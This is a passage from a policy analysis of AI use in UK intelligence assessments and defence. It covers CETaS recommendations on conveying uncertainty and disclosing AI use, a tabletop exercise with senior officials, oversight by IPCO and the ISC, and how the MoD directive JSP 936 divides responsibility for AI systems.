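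A single confidence rating also merges doubts that have different remedies. A new tool with excellent test results and an old tool with a long record of moderate performance could receive the same rating, but more experience would resolve much of the doubt about the new tool and little of the doubt about the old one. An analyst might also count the same errors twice, by weakening "highly likely" to "likely" because of the model's errors and then lowering the confidence rating for the same reason. A single rating would be safer if one plain sentence beside it stated the most likely kind of error and how that error would affect the decision.

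### When to tell the minister about AI

Hughes and colleagues do not want every use of AI labelled. If a tool merely helped to corroborate a source, mentioning it could distract the reader. One interviewee also warned that details about a tool might lead decision-makers to give it too much weight and discard other evidence. But when the AI result is crucial, an error in it could invalidate the whole assessment.

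The authors recommend that PHIA set a threshold for disclosure and standard terms for AI-related caveats, but they do not propose a threshold themselves. Their participants generally thought that in most cases a final report needed to mention only that AI had played a part, because the analyst would already have accounted for the tool's limits.

The authors' contrast suggests a workable rule, which is to ask whether the judgement would change if the AI result were wrong. If it would, the minister should know what the tool contributed and what else supports the judgement. If the broadcaster's original recording already proves the video is fake, the classifier hardly matters. Merely stating that AI played a part would be of little use in either case, because the minister still would not know whether the conclusion depends on it.

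### Sixteen officials and a fictitious classifier

The tabletop exercise, held in January 2024, tested how decision-makers respond to this kind of information. Sixteen senior officials from many departments and agencies worked through a high-stakes scenario about election security. The researchers gave them assessments supposedly informed by AI, with results from a fictitious but technically plausible classification system.

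The officials examined the AI material much more closely than they usually would other intelligence. All of them were uncomfortable with results that nobody could interpret, and they asked for corroboration that people could understand and for context from open and secret sources. Only a minority asked for technical details such as the system's past use, test results and training.

They generally trusted AI more to identify events than to establish causes. They thought an AI result could justify an investigation or guide the collection of more information, but was not enough on its own for high-stakes action. Dstl's distinction between puzzles, which have checkable answers, and mysteries, which arise from human behaviour and may have no definite answer, supports this view. Whether someone has altered a video is a puzzle, but why a foreign government would release it now is closer to a mystery,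 and a classifier that sorts videos provides little evidence about motive.

The demand for corroboration is harder to reconcile with the authors' case for adopting AI. They value AI partly because it can find patterns that people would miss, but other sources are least likely to confirm those findings at first. Officials can satisfy both aims by treating such a finding as a reason to look further, provided they have time. An agency could look for the original recording if the election were three weeks away, but on the evening before the vote the minister might have to act on the flag or ignore it.

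Participants who understood the technology led the discussion, and parts of it excluded those who did not. One official "just didn't feel confident enough to make a decision". Another could not have made a policy decision without first discussing the model with an expert. Participants saw the specialist in the room as essential.

These results are a useful guide to what officials may ask for, but a single scenario with 16 people who knew they were being observed cannot show how decision-makers in general behave. The report describes no comparison group that received the same intelligence from a human source, so the exercise cannot measure how much of the extra scrutiny was due to AI. Because the classifier was fictitious, the exercise also cannot test whether the officials' caution was justified.

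### Layered reports, training and briefings

Hughes and colleagues proposed layered reports because readers' expertise varies. Every reader would get a main assessment in ordinary language and could request technical information on the system's performance and limits, perhaps as an annex. This would keep the main assessment short without withholding the evidence. But readers would have to know what to ask for, and the official who lacked the confidence to decide would probably not have requested the annex.

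Training is meant to narrow that gap. For analysts, the UK Intelligence Assessment Academy would first establish what each organisation needs. Hughes and colleagues want analysts to learn how to interact with models and to experiment in simulated settings. Ellison would emphasise understanding and questioning AI results rather than operating the tools. Separating the two works when a specialist team runs a classifier, but it works less well with a language model, because the analyst who types the question is also the operator, and a badly framed question can spoil the answer.

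Decision-makers and their staff would receive basic briefings on AI and how organisations test it. Hughes and colleagues support this with evidence from the Covid-19 Inquiry, which heard that Boris Johnson had struggled with key terms, statistics and charts as Prime Minister. The training is needed, but its stated aim of building decision-makers' trust is questionable, because good training would sometimes reduce trust. Knack described the aim better in 2022, when she spoke of maintaining "the appropriate level of trust".

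The last measure is a short, optional expert briefing just before a meeting where an important decision depends on AI. The JIO and the National Security Secretariat, which supports the National Security Council, would jointly arrange it, drawing on the government's chief scientific advisers and scientific advisory councils. Ministers would hear about the main limitations and have time to consider the confidence ratings. For the video, an adviser could explain in a few minutes how often the classifier flags genuine footage.

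Officials who know little about AI may not realise that they need a briefing, so briefings should probably be the default whenever a judgement would not hold up without the AI result. Hughes and colleagues expect briefings may eventually become unnecessary as decision-makers grow more comfortable with AI. Comfort is a poor reason to stop them, because people can get used to an unreliable tool as easily as to a reliable one. A record of correct results on similar problems would be a better reason.

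## Responsibility for AI use and the fit with defence policy

Hughes and colleagues say that whoever produces an assessment must answer for it if AI contributes to a mistake, and must evaluate the model's accuracy and error rates and allow for its limits. But they are inconsistent about who that is. Their executive summary names the "intelligence function", meaning the organisation or team, while the body of the report and its conclusion name the individual analyst.

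### What an analyst can answer for

The difference matters most when somebody else built the tool. Suppose GCHQ runs a classifier that marks a video as fake, and a JIO analyst uses the result in an assessment. The analyst can reasonably be held responsible for asking how often the classifier is wrong, looking for other evidence and wording the judgement accordingly. But the analyst can't inspect the training data, and may not know that engineers changed the model the week before. If GCHQ bought the classifier, it may not know all of this either. CETaS (2024) warned in a policy brief that government may lose direct oversight of a system's design when it outsources stages of the work.

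The duty is therefore fair to an individual analyst only if the output comes with test results and the analyst may decline to rely on it when it doesn't. An organisation can do much more, since it can hire specialists, demand evidence from a supplier and withdraw a tool. It makes sense to hold the organisation responsible for whether a tool is fit for a task, and the analyst responsible for how much weight they give a particular output in an assessment.

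The Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026) supports this kind of division. The committee, a cross-party group from both Houses of Parliament, found that large technology companies are too free to pass liability to the organisations that deploy their systems. It argued that the duty to prevent harm should fall on those best able to prevent it. The committee wrote about AI in general, but its reasoning also applies to an analyst several steps away from a model's developers.

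### Who oversees the agencies

The head of each intelligence agency runs it under the authority of a Secretary of State, the Home Secretary for MI5 and the Foreign Secretary for MI6 and GCHQ. Ministers also answer for the decisions they base on an assessment. Two outside bodies scrutinise the system.

The Investigatory Powers Commissioner, a current or former senior judge, oversees the use of covert powers such as interception. In 2024, the Commissioner's office (IPCO) set out which uses of AI it wants to examine, according to the *Investigatory Powers Commissioner's Annual Report 2024*. These include AI that helps staff apply for a covert power, carry out authorised activity, analyse the resulting data, or decide what to keep, share or delete, even when the AI is a feature of ordinary office software. Inspectors now raise the subject on their visits. IPCO's main concerns are whether AI lets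 authorities investigate more people, and how it changes the intrusion into those people's privacy (IPCO, 2025).

These questions are important, but they are separate from whether an assessment is right. If an analyst runs a classifier on a video that anyone can watch online, the analyst uses no covert power, so IPCO has little reason to look. Capacity is also a problem. When he published the 2024 report, the Commissioner said that the work demanded "greater technical expertise" and that constrained resources were a persistent concern (IPCO's *Publication of Investigatory Powers Commissioner's 2024 Annual Report*).

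The *AI Proportionality Assessment Aid* (2025), by IPCO's Technology Advisory Panel, goes further into how a model works. The panel, a group of outside experts, lists questions for four stages of a model's life: concept, development, operation and use of the results. Some directly concern responsibility, such as who may change a model's settings, who decides how often to retrain it, and what happens after a harmful error. Another is whether people can realistically inspect the results as fast as the model produces them. The aid is neither IPCO policy nor the legal test of proportionality.

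The panel states that it built on a framework CETaS published in 2023, so this is also a documented case of CETaS influencing oversight. Carter did not help write that framework. Muffy Calder, who chairs the panel, wrote it with two others, so the panel was partly developing its own chair's work.

Parliament's Intelligence and Security Committee has a broader remit, which covers the policies, spending, administration and operations of MI5, MI6, GCHQ, Defence Intelligence and the JIO, among others. Its nine members could therefore examine how AI affects assessments. The reports and inquiries listed in the committee's *ISC Annual Report 2023–2025 Press Notice* (2025) dealt with China, international partnerships, Iran and cloud technologies, and none was devoted to AI. The committee also complained that its resources and remit had long been inadequate.

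In November 2026, the campaign group Privacy International argued in *Artificial Intelligence Agencies* that the law itself is too weak, because the agencies can be exempt from safeguards in data protection, human rights and equality law, and because the Investigatory Powers Act leaves serious gaps on AI. The most immediate check on an error of judgement in an assessment is still that colleagues and the Joint Intelligence Committee challenge it before a minister reads it.

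### How JSP 936 divides responsibility

Defence has set out who answers for what in much more detail. The Ministry of Defence's *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (2024), usually called JSP 936, is a directive on developing and using AI. It rests on five ethical principles that the ministry adopted in 2022:

- **Human-centricity:** teams assess the good and bad effects of a system on people throughout its life.
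- **Responsibility:** people are accountable for what the system does and have defined means of controlling it.
- **Understanding:** everyone involved understands the system and its outputs well enough for their role.
- **Bias and harm mitigation:** those in charge act to reduce unintended bias and harm.
- **Reliability:** teams can demonstrate that the system is reliable, robust and secure.

An invented case shows how the process works. Suppose Defence Intelligence, the ministry's own intelligence organisation, wants software that spots missile launchers in satellite images. The team has to assess the ethical risks at the outset, and again whenever a material change affects them. It then rates the residual risk, which combines the likelihood and impact of harm that remain if all the safeguards work as intended. This rating determines who has to approve the project:

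| Residual risk | Level of approval |
|---|---|
| Critical or severe | The Second Permanent Secretary, one of the ministry's most senior civil servants, or exceptionally ministers |
| Major | A body that oversees the whole of defence, such as the Investment Approvals Committee |
| Moderate or minor | The organisation itself, which may delegate the decision |

Such a rating depends heavily on whether the safeguards work. The team might propose that an image analyst check every flag, and lower the rating from severe to moderate on that basis. But the analyst would catch only false alarms and would never see launchers that the software missed, so the risk of missing one would be as high as before. Approvers should therefore ask which errors each safeguard prevents and what evidence shows that it does.

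Outsiders cannot easily judge how the ministry scores these risks, because the detailed method is in Part 2 of the directive. *Supporting Resources*, a page accompanying a defence AI ethics tool, describes Part 2 as unavailable to the general public.

For testing, JSP 936 distinguishes verification, which shows that a system meets its requirements, from validation, which shows that it meets the user's needs. Testers have to cover the full range of conditions for which the developers designed the system, including the extremes. For the launcher software, these might be certain sensors, seasons and types of terrain. The team also has to show that the software behaves safely outside those conditions, for example when snow covers a site. A separate team verifies the model on data kept apart from the training data. After an update, testers have to check old abilities as well as new ones, which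 is a clearer rule on updates than anything in the CETaS accreditation proposal.

If the remaining gaps in the evidence are too risky, the ministry prohibits the use of AI. In other cases a team may be able to argue that the AI is no riskier than the people or technology it replaces. This standard is sensible, but it needs a baseline. If Defence Intelligence had never measured how many launchers its analysts miss, it could not show that the software was at least as good.

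The directive also requires designers to involve users in development and testing. They must analyse which tasks fall to people and which to the AI, partly to make sure there is no "accountability gap". It says training should help users judge how far to trust the system in different conditions, and should include unusual cases that force them to fall back on other methods.

Each major organisation in the ministry appoints a Responsible AI Senior Officer (RAISO), who makes sure that its projects have suitable assurance. If another organisation developed the launcher software, its RAISO would have to check before the handover that Defence Intelligence had proper arrangements for accountability. The RAISO on the receiving side would have to understand and accept the risk. Every year, each organisation's executive board sends the Second Permanent Secretary a statement of ethical assurance, backed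 by auditable evidence.

The handover rule addresses the problem of the JIO analyst and the GCHQ classifier. JSP 936 states that an AI system's behaviour is "not solely the responsibility of the operator" and requires the ministry to identify who is responsible for each contributing factor, such as the accuracy of the training data. Hughes and colleagues propose no equivalent requirement. Their accreditation proposal would give organisations evidence about a tool but does not specify who would be responsible for a fault the testers missed.

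### Whom the directive binds

All Ministry of Defence staff, from researchers to end users, have to apply JSP 936, so it covers Defence Intelligence. It applies to suppliers through their contracts. It does not appear to bind MI5, MI6 or GCHQ, which the *Independent Review of the Investigatory Powers Act 2016* (2023) describes as the UK's three "non-military" intelligence agencies. The directive never mentions them, and the Ministry of Defence's *Laying the Groundwork* (2025) does not include them in its list of organisations with a RAISO. The list also omits the JIO, which is part of the Cabinet Office.

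The agencies have detailed AI policies of their own, but two analysts who follow the same PHIA standards, one in Defence Intelligence and one in the JIO, can still have different duties when they use the same model.

### Where the two approaches agree and differ

CETaS and the ministry both want explanations suited to the people who will read them, monitoring for as long as a system is in use, and human responsibility for the result. Both also look for evidence beyond the AI. JSP 936 recommends identifying alternative sources when a system gives an operator "advice", and having a subject expert check its output when that output supports important or risky decisions.

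The directive and the 2024 CETaS report also each cover subjects the other omits. The directive covers AI tools from allied countries and attacks on AI systems, both of which the CETaS report excluded. A RAISO has to be satisfied that a foreign system meets UK policy before the ministry uses it. The CETaS report explains how to use the Probability Yardstick and the Analytical Confidence Rating to convey a model's uncertainty to a minister, which the directive does not cover.

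The clearest disagreement is over disclosure. The ministry requires disclosure whenever AI helped make a product, such as a document or an image. Hughes and colleagues would have PHIA set a threshold, so that minor uses need not be disclosed. The directive narrows this difference slightly by excluding common office software where the resulting material carries little risk. The directive also recommends that, for high-risk products, the person who owns the risk of a decision should be able to see how the AI was developed, used and tested, which is similar to the layered reports that CETaS proposed.

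A universal label is easy to enforce, and it stops analysts from deciding that an embarrassing use of AI was too minor to mention. But it tells readers little once most documents carry it. The Ministry of Defence's own publications show how much the wording matters. A note in JSP 936 says an "AI/Human partnership" supported production of the cover page and foreword, which leaves the reader to guess what the AI did. The ministry's 2025 report is more helpful because it specifies that AI did spell checks and summarisation and that people reviewed the results.

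The two rules could also clash in practice. A Defence Intelligence report might reach the JIO with an AI label, and the JIO might omit the label from its assessment because the AI's part fell below PHIA's threshold. The minister would then read the same finding with less information about its origin. A reasonable solution would be for organisations to record every use of AI and pass the record on with the material, but to tell the minister only when the judgement depends on the AI. Reviewers could then check whether analysts had applied the threshold honestly.

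The difference over opaque models is mainly one of emphasis. The Ministry of Defence accepts that nobody may be able to explain an individual decision, and holds that a system's "effectiveness and performance", as shown by testing, are what matter. It still recommends designing models to be as interpretable as their context requires. The senior officials in the CETaS exercise were less willing to rely on test results and wanted corroboration they could understand.

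The better approach depends on whether anyone can check the answers. Experts can test software that finds launchers on thousands of images for which they already know the answer, and its average performance is a good guide to how it will do on similar images. Test results are a much weaker guide when the question is why a foreign leader has moved those launchers, which is a mystery in Dstl's sense, so the officials were right to ask for other evidence.

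### Defence practice since 2024

The Ministry of Defence reviewed the first round of assurance statements in October 2025 and judged its use of responsible AI practices to be at a "formative stage". Seventeen organisations had nominated a RAISO, among them the Army, Dstl and the Cyber and Specialist Operations Command. More than half had introduced guidance and training on AI ethics, and a minority reported not yet using AI. The biggest difficulty across all the statements was a shortage of suitably qualified staff. The organisations also wanted more consistent contract terms for suppliers, and had more work to do to turn the general policy into guidance for particular uses.

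The ministry also clarified that RAISOs do not develop, test or certify systems, and that they can delegate some of their duties to specialists. A RAISO's acceptance of a tool therefore does not replace a technical assessment, which may be hard to get because qualified staff are in short supply. The Army cautioned that governance should not become "overly bureaucratic".

The review is a useful summary of what organisations say about themselves, but weak evidence that the system prevents harm. It does not give the number of AI systems at each level of risk, or the number of projects that approvers rejected or stopped. It also does not describe any incident in which people caught a fault by following the rules. The ministry concluded that the level of governance matched the level of AI activity, but nobody outside the ministry can check this without figures like these.

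The Defence AI Centre, which gives the ministry's organisations technical guidance, has since published an *AI Practitioner's Handbook*. According to Whittaker's *AI and Defence*, written for the law firm Burges Salmon, the handbook offers checklists, templates for model cards and system cards, and a map of what evidence a team needs at each stage and to whom it should refer problems. It encourages teams to include business, technical and user roles so that they test a system from each point of view. Its material on law, ethics and governance was still in development when Whittaker wrote.

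The defence cards resemble the system card that Powell and Oswald designed for national security. This does not show that one came from the other, since developers across the industry use similar documents. JSP 936 appeared seven months after the CETaS report on strategic decisions and shares several of its ideas, but it lists no CETaS work among its references, so the report's influence on it is also uncertain.

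The ministry committed to reviewing the directive at least every two years, which made a review due by November 2026. The directive treats language models mostly as one kind of software among many. It warns that their believable but false output may mislead operators, and recommends that researchers who use them for analysis assess the risk to scientific rigour. Systems that carry out long tasks with little supervision are now common, and a revision could usefully specify who is responsible for the steps that nobody monitored.

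### Uptake of the six recommendations

There is little public evidence that the government has acted on the six recommendations of April 2024. The recommendations were for PHIA guidance on uncertainty and disclosure, layered reports, a study of analysts' training needs, training for decision-makers, expert briefings and an accreditation programme.

PHIA's March 2025 standards contain neither a disclosure threshold nor standard wording for AI-related caveats. PHIA may have issued separate guidance inside government.

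Accreditation is the recommendation most likely to produce public evidence that it has been adopted, because suppliers would need to know the requirements. In January 2026, *Growing the UK's AI Assurance Market in Defence and Security* found that several factors still limited the supply of and demand for outside assurance, and national security organisations did most assurance work themselves. A central programme that accredits both the systems and the testing would be new.

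Organisations could adopt the other four recommendations without outsiders knowing, for example by adding a technical annex to a secret report or briefing a minister before a meeting. The Intelligence and Security Committee could still find out, because its remit covers the JIO and the National Security Secretariat, the two bodies that would arrange the briefings.
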